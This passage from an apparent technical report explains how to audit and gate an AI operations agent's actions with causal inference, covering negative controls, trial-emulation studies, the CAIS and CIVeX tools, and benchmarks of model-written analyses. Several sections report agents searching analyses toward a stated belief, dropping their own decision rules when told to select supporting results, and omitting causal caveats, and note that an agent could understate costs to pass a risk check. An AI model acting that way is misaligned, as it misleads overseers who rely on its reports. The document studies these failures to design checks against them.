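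A gate often has to test for more than that. Suppose the feature were worthwhile only if it cut the targeted measure by at least half. The gate would approve it at a 54% reduction but should refuse it at 43%. Young and Dillon recommend repeating the analysis with such a threshold in place of zero. They also point out that the recorded variables explained almost none of the variation in the targeted measure, a warning sign that was visible without the experiment.

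### Comparisons that should show no effect

A negative control is a comparison in which the action can't have had an effect, so any difference that appears must have another source. Suppose the company runs a second service on separate machines, and surges in traffic cause trouble for both at once. Restarting the first service does nothing to the second. But the second recovers in 80% of cases when the first has a mild incident and in 40% when it has a severe one. The second service's recovery rate is then

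After restarts of the first service: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%

Otherwise: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

Restarting the first service appears to help the second by 24 points, which is impossible, so the agent has evidence of confounding even though its data has no severity column.

Subtracting the 24 points from the original 18 gives −6, which is close to the true effect only because severity affects the two services almost equally. If the second service recovered in 90% of cases during mild incidents and 80% during severe ones, the false effect would be 6 points and the corrected estimate +12. If severity didn't affect the second service at all, the negative control would show no difference and the confounding would go unnoticed. Using a negative control therefore requires knowing that it shares the hidden cause, and the log doesn't contain the variable needed to check this.

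Insurance records allow similar checks on drug studies. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, chose control outcomes before analysing each drug. The drug has no effect on some of these outcomes and a well-established effect on others, and a sound analysis should find that effect.

### Calibrating the log against a small experiment

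An experiment that is too small to measure an effect can still show that a log is biased. Suppose the agent uses a coin toss to decide whether to restart the service in each of 100 incidents, and restarts it in 50. If the result equals the true value, −7.5 points, its 95% interval runs from about −26 to +11. That interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that restarts do harm. Establishing that would take around 1,240 incidents. But the gap between the experiment and the log is 25.5 points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 45, so the log almost certainly overstates the benefit. An experiment of this size would detect the bias about three times in four.

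The agent could then subtract 25.5 points from later estimates. This assumes that the bias stays the same, but the bias depends on how operators choose which incidents to restart. Suppose a new policy requires them to restart severe incidents first, so that 80% of restarted incidents are now severe. The raw difference becomes −33 points because the bias has changed sign. Subtracting 25.5 gives −58.5, which doubles the error. The agent could not tell from the outcome column that the old correction no longer applies.

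### How often observational analyses match trials

Researchers can measure the bias that remains after adjustment by comparing an analysis of records from ordinary practice with a randomised trial. The RCT-DUPLICATE project, led by Wang and Schneeweiss, did this for 32 drug trials. For each trial, the researchers selected patients who resembled its participants from three US insurance databases, matched the groups taking each drug on more than 100 characteristics, and registered the plan before looking at the results.

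The correlation between the database estimates and the trial results was 0.82, and 66% of the estimates fell within the trial's 95% interval. Individual comparisons varied widely. In these four, a ratio below 1 favours the drug being tested.

| Trial and condition | Database, raw | Database, adjusted | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER, diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT, osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
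| PARADIGM-HF, heart failure | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| IMPACT, chronic lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

In LEADER, adjustment removed most of the bias. In HORIZON-PFT, it changed an apparent harm into a benefit, so the raw data showed the effect in the wrong direction, as they do in the restart log. But in IMPACT, the adjusted estimate still indicated harm, with an interval entirely above 1, while the trial showed a clear benefit.

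Factors other than hidden causes could also explain such failures. Insurance records may measure the outcome differently, and patients in ordinary care stop taking drugs sooner than trial participants do. The correlation was 0.93 in the 16 cases where the database could closely reproduce the trial's design, and 0.53 in the other 16. However, the researchers divided the trials this way after seeing the results, and they had chosen all 32 because insurance data seemed suited to reproducing them.

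A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement across 106 such comparisons from 49 studies. The correlation between observational and trial estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 comparisons that followed the trial's design closely. In 59% of the comparisons, the observational estimate was within 20% of the trial's.

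Even these figures may overstate how well the method works, because the review reports that the observational analyses came after the trials were published and that only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Analysts who know a trial's result can unintentionally make choices that reproduce it. The review also cites earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues on 16 comparisons in which the observational studies came first and markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. An agent deciding whether to act must always predict the effect before anyone has run the trial. RCT-DUPLICATE offers a little reassurance, because it included two trials that were still running and its predictions agreed with both.

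A gate has to get each decision right, so good agreement on average would not be enough. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021) combined 29 reviews and found little average difference between observational studies and trials. But 43.2% of the individual comparisons showed differences it classed as extreme, and in 17.6% the two kinds of study differed significantly, with estimates in opposite directions.

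Online advertising is a harder case, even with far more data. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 randomised experiments on Facebook with more than 5,000 recorded features. They discarded the control groups and tried to recover each advertisement's effect by comparing users who saw it with users who did not. One method matched users on their estimated chance of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, also predicted what each user would do and corrected for both predictions. The figures below are median increases in the action the advertiser wanted.

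| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning usually came closer to the experimental results than a raw comparison did, but its estimates still differed significantly from those results in about three quarters of the 1,673 outcomes tested. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. An automated auction decides who sees each advertisement, using details of that moment that the platform doesn't keep. The 5,000 features describe the users well but don't record how the auction selected them.

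The results for job training are more encouraging. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) used US tax records covering 327 million adults to predict what participants in training programmes would have earned without the training. Across 37 randomised trials, the correlation between its estimates and the trial results was 0.93. The typical error was $2,073 a year, slightly smaller than the $2,126 that chance alone produces in the trials. On the same trials, older methods had more than twice as much bias. The improvement came from combining long work histories with models flexible enough to use them.

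Past earnings have a lot to do with who enrols in job training, and the tax records contain them. Facebook's logs lack the equivalent information about its auctions. This suggests that designers of an audited agent should record whatever the decision-maker could see when making each decision. This is easier for an AI agent than for a human operator. Any outside cause of the agent's choice must act through its input, so adjusting for the complete input would block every back-door path, provided the agent's choices contained some randomness. Keeping that much data can be expensive, though, and Gordon and colleagues doubt that advertising platforms could justify the cost.

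Chetty and colleagues allow for hidden causes by using the 37 trials to measure how large the bias usually is, then adding that uncertainty to estimates for programmes that nobody has tested. This extends the coin-toss calibration from one comparison to many, so the correction no longer depends on a single bias staying constant. It does assume that the bias in a new programme comes from the same distribution as in the 37 tested ones, which they consider credible only for similar programmes serving similar people. To use this method, an operations team would need its own collection of experiments on restarts and comparable actions.

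### Asking a language model what is missing

Nobody can tell from the log which causes are missing, but a language model might suggest some. Xiang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four published health studies containing 11 E-values. Each model received the exposure, the outcome, the measured confounders and the effect size. It had to calculate the E-value without the formula, judge whether hidden confounding could explain the result, and name three possible confounders.

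ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 values correctly, while DeepSeek's answers were off by as much as 0.23. This difference matters little for an audited agent, because an approved tool can do the calculation without error.

The judgements were less useful. The models had to choose between "unlikely", "possibly" and "highly likely". DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time. The other three mostly followed the size of the E-value, which the agent would already have. For the five results with E-values between 1.7 and 2.1, all four models answered "possibly". The restart log's E-value is 1.95, so it would probably get the same answer, which is of little use to a gate.

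The suggested confounders were more promising. For smoking and lung scarring, all four models proposed genetic susceptibility and exposure to dust or other hazards at work, neither of which the original study had measured. Xiang and colleagues found the suggestions plausible throughout, but could not test whether any of these factors had biased the results. At least one suggestion was doubtful. For a study of Alzheimer's drugs, Gemini listed how well patients kept to their treatment, which can't be a confounder because it happens only after treatment starts. An engineer should therefore check where each suggestion belongs in the graph before anyone collects the data.

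### When the request is for practical help

A model that can list hidden causes when asked may not mention them otherwise. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four newer models six short business scenarios, each with a correlation that didn't justify a causal conclusion. In one, firms that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but they also differed from other firms in size and industry. Half the prompts asked for an academic examination of the causal relationship, and half asked for advice that a manager could present at a meeting. Each model answered every version ten times, giving 480 answers.

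An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or possible reverse causation. In a separate run, Okumura replied to each piece of practical advice with one sentence asking the model to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships.

| Model | Cautious when asked for an academic examination | Cautious when asked for practical advice | Cautious after the request to reconsider |
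|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the cautious practical answers came from one scenario, which asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. The other five scenarios asked for help with a proposal or an explanation, and only 1 of those 200 answers was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference between the scenarios after seeing the results. Because only one scenario asked how to judge adoption, something else about it could have caused the caution.

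The academic prompt and the request to reconsider both mention causal relationships, but the practical prompt does not. So the experiment mainly shows that these models recognise the problem when prompted but rarely raise it themselves. The size of the drop is less certain. All the prompts were in Japanese, and the scenarios all concerned companies adopting AI. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every answer, including its own, although its grades matched Okumura's on 90% of a sample of 50. Okumura limited most answers to about 1,000 tokens, which may have cut off caveats at the end of longer ones.

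An operations agent mostly receives practical requests, such as to get the service working again, and an 18-point difference in the log favors restarting. Okumura suggests giving the causal check to a separate agent that doesn't write the proposal, but has not tested this. A simpler precaution would be for ordinary code to prompt for a list of missing causes before every consequential action, so the model doesn't have to remember to raise the question. If the list includes severity, an engineer can add it to the log, and the agent will then have the severity data it needs from later incidents.

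## Restricting the system to approved analysis tools

Once the log has a severity column, the audited design uses a language model and an approved tool to turn the log's rows into an estimate. The model reads the question, works out which columns hold the action and the outcome, and picks a method. The tool then does the calculation. The design does not allow the model to write a new program for each question.

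For the restart decision, the model might call a tool named "adjusted difference" with three settings: restart as the action, recovery as the outcome, and severity as the variable to adjust for. The tool returns −7.5 points, and anyone who repeats the call gets the same figure. A reviewer can test the tool once, on made-up data with a known effect, and then only has to read the three settings for each decision. But if the model leaves the third setting empty, the tool returns +18 points without an error message, because the code runs the same way whatever the columns mean.

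### One question through a working system

*Causal AI Scientist*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes an agent of this kind called CAIS. The public code, causalNLP's *Causal AI Scientist*, is credited to Vishal Verma, Sawal Acharya and colleagues and divides the work into four stages. An example in the software's documentation, Causal Agent's *Method Selection Decision Tree*, shows what happens when a check fails. The example uses a survey of 5,000 people to study whether more education raises wages.

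1. **Reading the data.** Code profiles the columns and missing values. The language model reads the description of the dataset and picks years of education as the action, hourly wages as the outcome, and family background and demographics as variables to adjust for. It also looks for instruments and finds month of birth, which affects the age at which children start school.
2. **Choosing a method.** The system works through a decision tree with fixed rules. Nobody randomised education, the survey does not follow people over time, and no cutoff decides who gets more schooling. There is a possible instrument, so the tree leads to instrumental-variable analysis.
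3. **Running diagnostics.** Code measures how strongly month of birth predicts education. The result is an F-statistic of 3.2, and the tool requires at least 10. The system rules out the instrument, returns to the tree and takes the next option, a linear regression with control variables.
4. **Estimating and reporting.** The system inserts the column names into a prewritten Python template and runs it. The language model then explains the estimate, its standard error and its confidence interval in plain words, along with the assumptions and any warnings from the diagnostics.

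The third stage replaced one set of assumptions with another. A valid instrument works even if an unmeasured variable, such as ability, affects both education and wages, while the regression assumes that no such variable is missing. The F-statistic shows that the instrument is weak, but not whether the regression's assumption is any more plausible. The documentation does tell users to acknowledge this limitation and try other specifications.

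Every branch of CAIS's decision tree ends in an estimation method. For a restart log with no severity column, no instrument and no other useful variables, the tree leads to a linear regression "with available controls", which gives an estimate of +18. If the graph included the hidden cause, the ID algorithm would report that the effect cannot be identified from the same log. CAIS therefore needs a separate check for identifiability before anyone uses its estimates to approve actions.

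The published flowchart also conflicts with the worked example. It assigns data with a continuous action and many recorded variables to a method called the generalised propensity score, but the example uses linear regression for such data. Someone approving the tool would have to check which method the code uses.

The first stage can fail if the model misreads the columns. A simplified code sample in CAIS's *Agent Architecture and Decision-Making Process* marks data as probably experimental if a column name contains "random" or "assignment". Incident logs often have an "assignment group" column for the team that received the ticket, so this rule could mistake them for experimental data. In the restart case, the balance test that CAIS runs on experimental data should catch the error, because the restarted incidents were mostly mild and the others mostly severe.

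CAIS had the best average performance across model families on *CauSciBench*, a benchmark covering the process from choosing variables to interpreting the result. Some frontier models did better with other prompts, so the tree may help weaker models most. Five people, including Acharya, worked on both the system and the benchmark.

### Who sets the plan

In CAIS, people set the tree and the templates, and the model decides which column fills each role. *Causal-Copilot* (2025) leaves more to the model, which can select, configure and run more than 20 methods, including discovery algorithms. Discovery algorithms often return different graphs for the same data, so the choice of algorithm can determine the answer before any estimation begins. The paper reports that this automatic selection outperformed its baseline methods.

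In the workflow that Netflix released as open source in 2026, a human analyst writes the plan and a template notebook (a document that mixes code with its results), according to InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference*. One agent, the actor, turns the plan into a detailed specification, fills in the notebook's settings and runs it. A second agent, the critic, rates the output as unsatisfactory, satisfactory with caveats or fully satisfactory, and recommends changes to the specification. The system saves the plans, specifications, plots and notebooks, so an analyst can rerun any step. CAIS's report gives the chosen method and its assumptions, and causal-learn+ records the agent's suggestions separately from the user's choices.

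Netflix used the workflow to estimate whether new kinds of entertainment, such as games, make subscribers stay longer. A Claude model given only the analyst's plan ran a simple linear regression. The full workflow produced an estimate a quarter as large, after its critic flagged that early adopters might differ from other subscribers and that a placebo test had failed. thenote.app's *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference*, a summary of Netflix's account, adds that the two groups overlapped poorly, so the agent kept only subscribers with counterparts in the other group.

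The smaller estimate is more believable, but nobody knows the true effect. It describes only the subscribers who remained after trimming, so some of the drop could come from that change in population and some from removing bias. Netflix says it combines audits of the process with human oversight because there is no known answer to check the estimate against. The audits should also cover discarded runs, because the actor can keep changing the settings until the critic approves.

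### How often model-written analyses go wrong

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, measured what happens without fixed tools. They had language models write their own analysis code and compared each result with a reference estimate from the same data. They scored four layers separately:

1. **Method recognition:** whether the model named the right kind of research design.
2. **Design specification:** whether it got the details right, including the exact effect to estimate, the comparison group and the assumptions.
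3. **Executable implementation:** whether its code ran.
4. **Estimand recovery:** whether the code returned the intended quantity.

The tasks came from four families of design: instrumental variables, difference-in-differences, regression discontinuity and event studies. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that received the action with the change in a group that did not. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as the test score needed for admission. Event studies follow an outcome around the date of an event.

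The first experiment used 100 synthetic scenarios and seven models, each with one attempt per scenario. Of the 700 programs, 426 ran, and 66 of those (15.5%) failed verification. In 40 cases the estimate was wrong, and in 26 the output contained no estimate that the scorer could extract. An estimate passed if

|model's estimate − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.5

With a reference of −7.5 points, any value between −3.75 and −11.25 would pass, which is an error of up to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues allowed an error of only 10%, the share of failures rose to 27.2%.

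When Claude Sonnet's code ran, it recovered the reference 98.0% of the time, compared with 22.2% for Kimi's. An overseer who checked only whether the accompanying explanation had the effect in the right direction would learn little about whether the number was right. A simple keyword check found that the stated direction matched the true one in 67.8% of correct analyses and 60.0% of incorrect ones.

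The 15.5% depends partly on decisions that Zhang and colleagues made after collecting most of the outputs. Earlier versions of the scoring gave 56.1% and 33.1%. The models ranked in the same order under the first and last versions.

The second experiment tested how much of the problem comes from the design. Zhang and colleagues took 23 published studies and paired each with a synthetic "twin" dataset that had the same identification structure. Nine models read about each study and committed to a design before seeing any data. The researchers stored a hash of each design, a short code that would change if anyone edited the design. The models then wrote code to carry out their designs. In a second version of this step, the models instead received the reference design, along with conventions such as how to calculate the standard error and which rows to include.

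| | Model's own design | Reference design and conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 21.1% | 53.6% |
| Correct estimate and standard error | 15.0% | 51.5% |

Even with the reference design, 48.5% of attempts failed to recover both figures. Most of these failures seem to have been programs that did not run. Where a model's code ran with both designs, the reference design raised recovery from 35.9% to 98.5%. These were probably easier cases, or models that write better code, so 98.5% is too optimistic as a general figure. The test conditions also caused some failures. Models could not correct errors and had few code libraries, and a limit on output length cut off 35 of the 608 calls.

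A fixed tool should prevent most failures of this kind because its code already runs, but it would not supply the right design. CausalVerify measures the problem that fixed tools address, but it does not test the tools themselves.

Approved tools might not prevent errors caused by incomplete data. In an early trial on a regression discontinuity task, all nine models wrote code that ran, but models from two different companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428. They had called rdrobust, a standard statistical package, on data with part of the range missing. Reviewing the package would not have prevented this error, so an approved tool should also check its input, for example by comparing the rows it receives with those in the original log.

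The reference answers are another limitation. Claude-family agents built the reference designs and the twins, under rules the researchers set and with their approval of the results, and the two Claude models in the test benefited most from them. Without those two models, recovery still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. Zhang and colleagues then built six more pairs, on which recovery rose from 6.1% to 24.1%. But on the last two pairs, the only ones where they fixed every convention before running any model, the whole gain came from the Claude models. These models may be better at the task, or they may share habits with the agents that wrote the answers.

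### Choosing the settings on real data

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests the choice of design on real data, using 174 questions about 139 datasets taken from 73 research papers and three textbooks. A system has to give a full specification and an estimate, which the benchmark scores separately. A leading language model chose the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got the whole specification right for only 38%.

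A specification counts as correct only if it names the right action, outcome and type of effect, plus details such as the instrument or the cutoff. Its control variables must include everything needed to remove confounding and exclude mediators and colliders that would introduce bias.

A tool menu mostly restricts the choice of strategy, which the model usually got right anyway in these results. The errors were in the settings, many of which CAIS leaves to the model. For recurring decisions such as restarts, it would be safer to approve the tool and its settings together, so that the model can request "the effect of restarting on recovery, adjusted for severity" but cannot drop severity from the calculation.

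CausalVerify reports a much higher score for design specification, 74.9%, but the two figures are hard to compare. At first, only 12.3% of the designs had no serious mismatch with the reference. The rate rose after the researchers stopped counting one type of mismatch and then cancelled 318 others, because the information given to the models did not settle those points. A model's score therefore depends a lot on how much the scorers expect it to work out for itself.

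Both benchmarks also contain only answerable questions. Sawarni and colleagues selected papers whose strategy was clear and defensible, and every executable task in CausalVerify has a reference estimate. The gate depends on the system declining when the data cannot determine an effect, and neither benchmark measures how often that happens.

### Picking a tool for its answer

An agent can also go wrong by choosing among valid analyses after seeing their results. Suppose restarts have no effect, and the agent can define recovery in four ways (within 5, 10, 30 or 60 minutes) and use any of five periods of the log. It then has 20 analyses to choose from. If the gate requires the lower end of a 95% interval to be above zero, each analysis has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be

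1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Real analyses of the same log overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%. All 20 analyses could use an approved tool correctly. Statisticians call this specification search, or p-hacking when the aim is a statistically significant result.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that agents can slant a search without being asked for a particular result. They gave Claude Code agents survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The instructions for 20 agents included a paragraph stating a pro-immigration belief, and those for another 20 included one stating an anti-immigration belief. All the instructions asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see its earlier results throughout, and then reported one of the 100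 models.

The two groups' reported effects differed by 0.020 on average, about 72% of the gap between pro- and anti-immigration researchers in an earlier study of 42 human teams. A gap of 0.008 remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to break any real connection with people's attitudes. The gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents explored, and widened further when they chose which result to report.

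The agents' notes show how this happened. Two of them got nearly the same negative result from a basic regression, then handled it in different ways that a statistician could defend. The one with the anti-immigration belief took the result as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed the result to differences between countries and added controls for them.

Reviewing the finished analyses did not reveal the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 (86%) of the 160 reports across this and three other questions. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field checked a sample of 40 reports, and 31 (78%) received majority approval, although the reviewers often disagreed with one another. A similar gap remained when the quantity that the agents had to estimate was fixed in advance. Each run cost about $1.68 and took 15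 minutes, so someone who wanted a particular answer could afford to try many times.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question and found no such effect of belief. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt and 20 times each with a prompt stating an anti-immigration belief. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. The belief changed which methods the agents used, but not in a direction that moved the results.

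Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a wider gap than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt. They also had each agent search a hundred models and report one, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Miao and colleagues also saw a gap before the final selection. The studies also used different versions of the agents. It would be unsafe to assume that a stated belief always biases an agent or that it never does.

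Alizadeh and colleagues then tried a third prompt, which told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

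Claude Code's conclusions changed with the third prompt, but its estimates barely did. With the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a rule from its own plan, such as requiring at least four of six effects to be negative and statistically significant. With the third prompt, only 2 of 20 did. Claude Code mostly left the rule out of its reasoning instead of loosening it.

A gate in ordinary code would prevent this failure, because the rule would apply whether or not the agent mentioned it. But it would not prevent the kind of search Miao and colleagues observed, because the agent selects the estimate before the gate receives it.

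### Committing to an analysis first

Scientists try to prevent specification search by preregistering their studies, which means publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adapts this to studies in which a language model labels the data. For example, if a model filled in the restart log's severity field from the text of each ticket, someone could keep rewording the prompt until the labels made restarts look beneficial. A plan published after that would not protect against the search, because the tickets and the model were available before the plan was published.

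Under this protocol, the researcher finalizes the prompt using existing models, then publishes it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The real analysis uses the first eligible model released after publication, so nobody could have adjusted the prompt to suit that model.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before AI-written text was common, were written by people or AI. In the other, they judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, where the later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the meals. In a preregistered test, six of the seven combinations that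 had produced a false effect on the previous model failed to produce one on the next.

About a quarter of the false effects therefore remained after the change of model, probably because models share some weaknesses. The protocol also covers only the labels, so it would not stop an agent from choosing among 20 analyses of correctly labelled incidents.

An operations agent has an easier option because new incidents keep arriving: it can commit to one analysis today and apply it to the next hundred incidents, which nobody could have searched in advance. Software would have to enforce the commitment. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, every neutral Claude Code run fitted more models than its written plan implied, 2.6 times as many on average. A program could store a hash of the plan, as Zhang and colleagues did, and refuse calls to tools outside the plan.

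### Comparing the answer with other possible answers

When an agent has already searched, its result can still be compared with the results of other defensible analyses. Miao and colleagues have agents with differing beliefs, and some with none, produce a large collection of analyses. They discard those that fail a review, then calculate an "m-value" for the reported result:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the result, share at or above it)

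An m-value measures how unusual a result is among different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value measures how unusual it would be if the data were different and the analysis stayed the same. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses for about $100. Of the results that human teams had reported in the earlier study, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones.

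An unusual answer may still be correct. Suppose agents produce 100 analyses of the restart log. Of these, 98 ignore severity and find a benefit of around 18 points, while two adjust for severity and find a loss. The analysis with the larger loss gets an m-value of 0.02 and the other gets 0.04, so both look suspicious. The method gives a sensible answer here only if the reviewers reject the 98 for ignoring severity.

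### Replaying the agent on resampled data

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, accept that a fully specified prompt would avoid the problem but argue that it would remove the flexibility that makes agents useful for research. They instead correct the p-value by rerunning the agent on many random parts of the data and recording how often it chooses the same analysis. They can do this because an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of its earlier results.

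If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whatever the results look like, the original p-value needs no correction. If it chooses the analysis more often when the results look good, the p-value is too small. The size of the problem is the selection multiplier:

λ = P(analysis chosen | its p-value looks favourable) / P(analysis chosen)

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. When there is no real effect, a valid p-value falls at or below any level t with probability t. Given that the agent chose this analysis, that probability becomes λ × t, so the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one.

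Suppose the agent reports that restarts help at weekends, with a p-value of 0.03. In the replays, it chooses the weekend analysis 60% of the time when the result looks at least that good, and 25% of the time overall. Then λ is 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4, and the corrected p-value is 0.072, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked each for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The correction brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%. Asking for a compelling finding encourages agents to search for one, so ordinary requests would probably produce fewer false findings.

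The method was also tried on data from published research. With data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because the results had already influenced which analyses they tried.

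The method assumes that the agent's pattern of choices stabilizes as the dataset grows, and that the agent reports accurately which analysis it ran. The prompt must also stay the same, because the replays do not account for an engineer who sees a disappointing answer and rewords the request. The replays also require the same version of the model, which may not stay available. Providers had already retired two of the models in CausalVerify by the time Zhang and colleagues published their results.

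If only a few tools are approved, replaying might be unnecessary. The gate's software could run all 20 analyses from the earlier example and allow the restart only if a result passed a stricter test. That test can use the same correction as for testing many independences. If each analysis has at most a 0.125% chance of passing by luck, the overall chance is at most 2.5%, even if the analyses overlap. However, the agent would miss more of the restarts that really help.

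Neither the replays nor the stricter test would correct for confounding. In the original log, the unadjusted comparison has a p-value below one in a hundred million. Even with a λ of 100, the corrected p-value would be below one in a million, and the restart would still appear to help.

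## Allowing an action only when its effect can be established

After an approved tool returns an estimate, the gate determines whether the system may act on it. In Rovai's CIVeX, the gate is an ordinary program that runs between the agent's proposal and the tool call. It returns one of four verdicts: execute, reject, experiment or abstain.

### From a proposal to a verdict

The agent submits its proposal as an "action frame" with six entries: the tool, the variable it will change, the new value, the outcome it should improve, the expected cost, and whether the action is reversible. In Rovai's example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table, which would speed up searches but slow down writes. The outcome is the time saved in milliseconds, and CIVeX has to work out how large that saving would be if the agent added the index.

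Four rules lead to the verdict. They use a committed graph, which someone fixed before the agent made its proposal.

1. If the action only reads or computes something, execute it. If the request is malformed or belongs to a forbidden class, reject it.
2. Check whether the graph identifies the effect through back-door or front-door adjustment.
3. If it does, estimate the effect and a lower confidence bound. Execute if the bound reaches the required benefit and the cost is within its limit. Otherwise, reject.
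4. If the graph does not identify the effect, call for an experiment, provided the action is reversible and affordable. Otherwise, abstain.

In the index example, the graph has two confounders, the volume of queries and the volume of writes, and the log records both. Adjusting for them gives an estimate of +3.10. The lower bound is

lower bound = estimate − 1.645 × standard error

which comes to +2.85. If the assumptions hold, a bound calculated this way is above the true effect in at most 5% of samples. The required benefit is 0, and the cost of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.5, so CIVeX executes the action.

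It also issues a causal certificate containing the graph, the assumptions, the identification argument, the estimate, the lower bound, a risk figure and a hash of the data. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that they have the same rows in the same order. Rovai defines the risk figure as an upper limit on potential harm, but the figure in the example, 0.05, is just the expected cost from the action frame. An agent that fills in its own action frame could therefore pass the risk check by understating the cost.

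For the restart, the estimate is −7.5 points and the lower bound is −12.9, so CIVeX rejects the action. It would also reject a restart with an estimate of +3 and the same standard error, because the lower bound would be about −2.4. Such a restart would probably help, and a longer log or an experiment might confirm that. But CIVeX calls for an experiment only when the graph does not identify the effect, so it would not call for one to make an imprecise estimate more precise.

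CIVeX can also take several candidate graphs and use the lowest of their bounds. The guarantee then requires only that the correct graph be among the candidates. The confounder graph gives −12.9 and the mediator graph +13.2, so an agent unsure which is right would not restart the service. Rovai's tests use a single graph throughout.

### Earlier methods that can return no solution

Statistical methods that decline to act on weak evidence are older than language-model agents. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a lower bound on how well a new policy would perform, using logs from an old one. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The method reweights each logged outcome by the ratio

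P(logged actions | new policy) / P(logged actions | old policy)

Suppose a script produced the restart log by restarting the service at random in 80% of mild incidents and 20% of severe ones. To evaluate a policy of never restarting, the method gives restarted incidents a weight of zero. Mild incidents left alone count 1/0.2 = 5 times, and severe ones 1/0.8 = 1.25 times:

(90 × 5 + 200 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 70%

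This gives the same result as the adjustment formula without using a graph, because the script's probabilities are known. When human operators choose the actions, the probabilities are usually unknown and may depend on things missing from the log. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a little hidden confounding at each step can heavily bias such estimates.

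The weights multiply, so they can also become very large over many steps. In one simulation with 20 steps per run, a weighted outcome could in theory reach about 2.5 billion, although the largest in 100,000 runs was 316. A standard formula gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. The 2015 method gave 0.154, close to the sample average of 0.191. This method caps the largest values, which can only lower the average, so its lower bound remains valid.

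*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three researchers, uses this bound to choose policies. The method uses a fifth of the data to pick one candidate and the rest to test it. If the lower bound on the candidate's performance is below a chosen baseline, the program returns "no solution found". It tests only one candidate because testing two on the same data could double the error rate.

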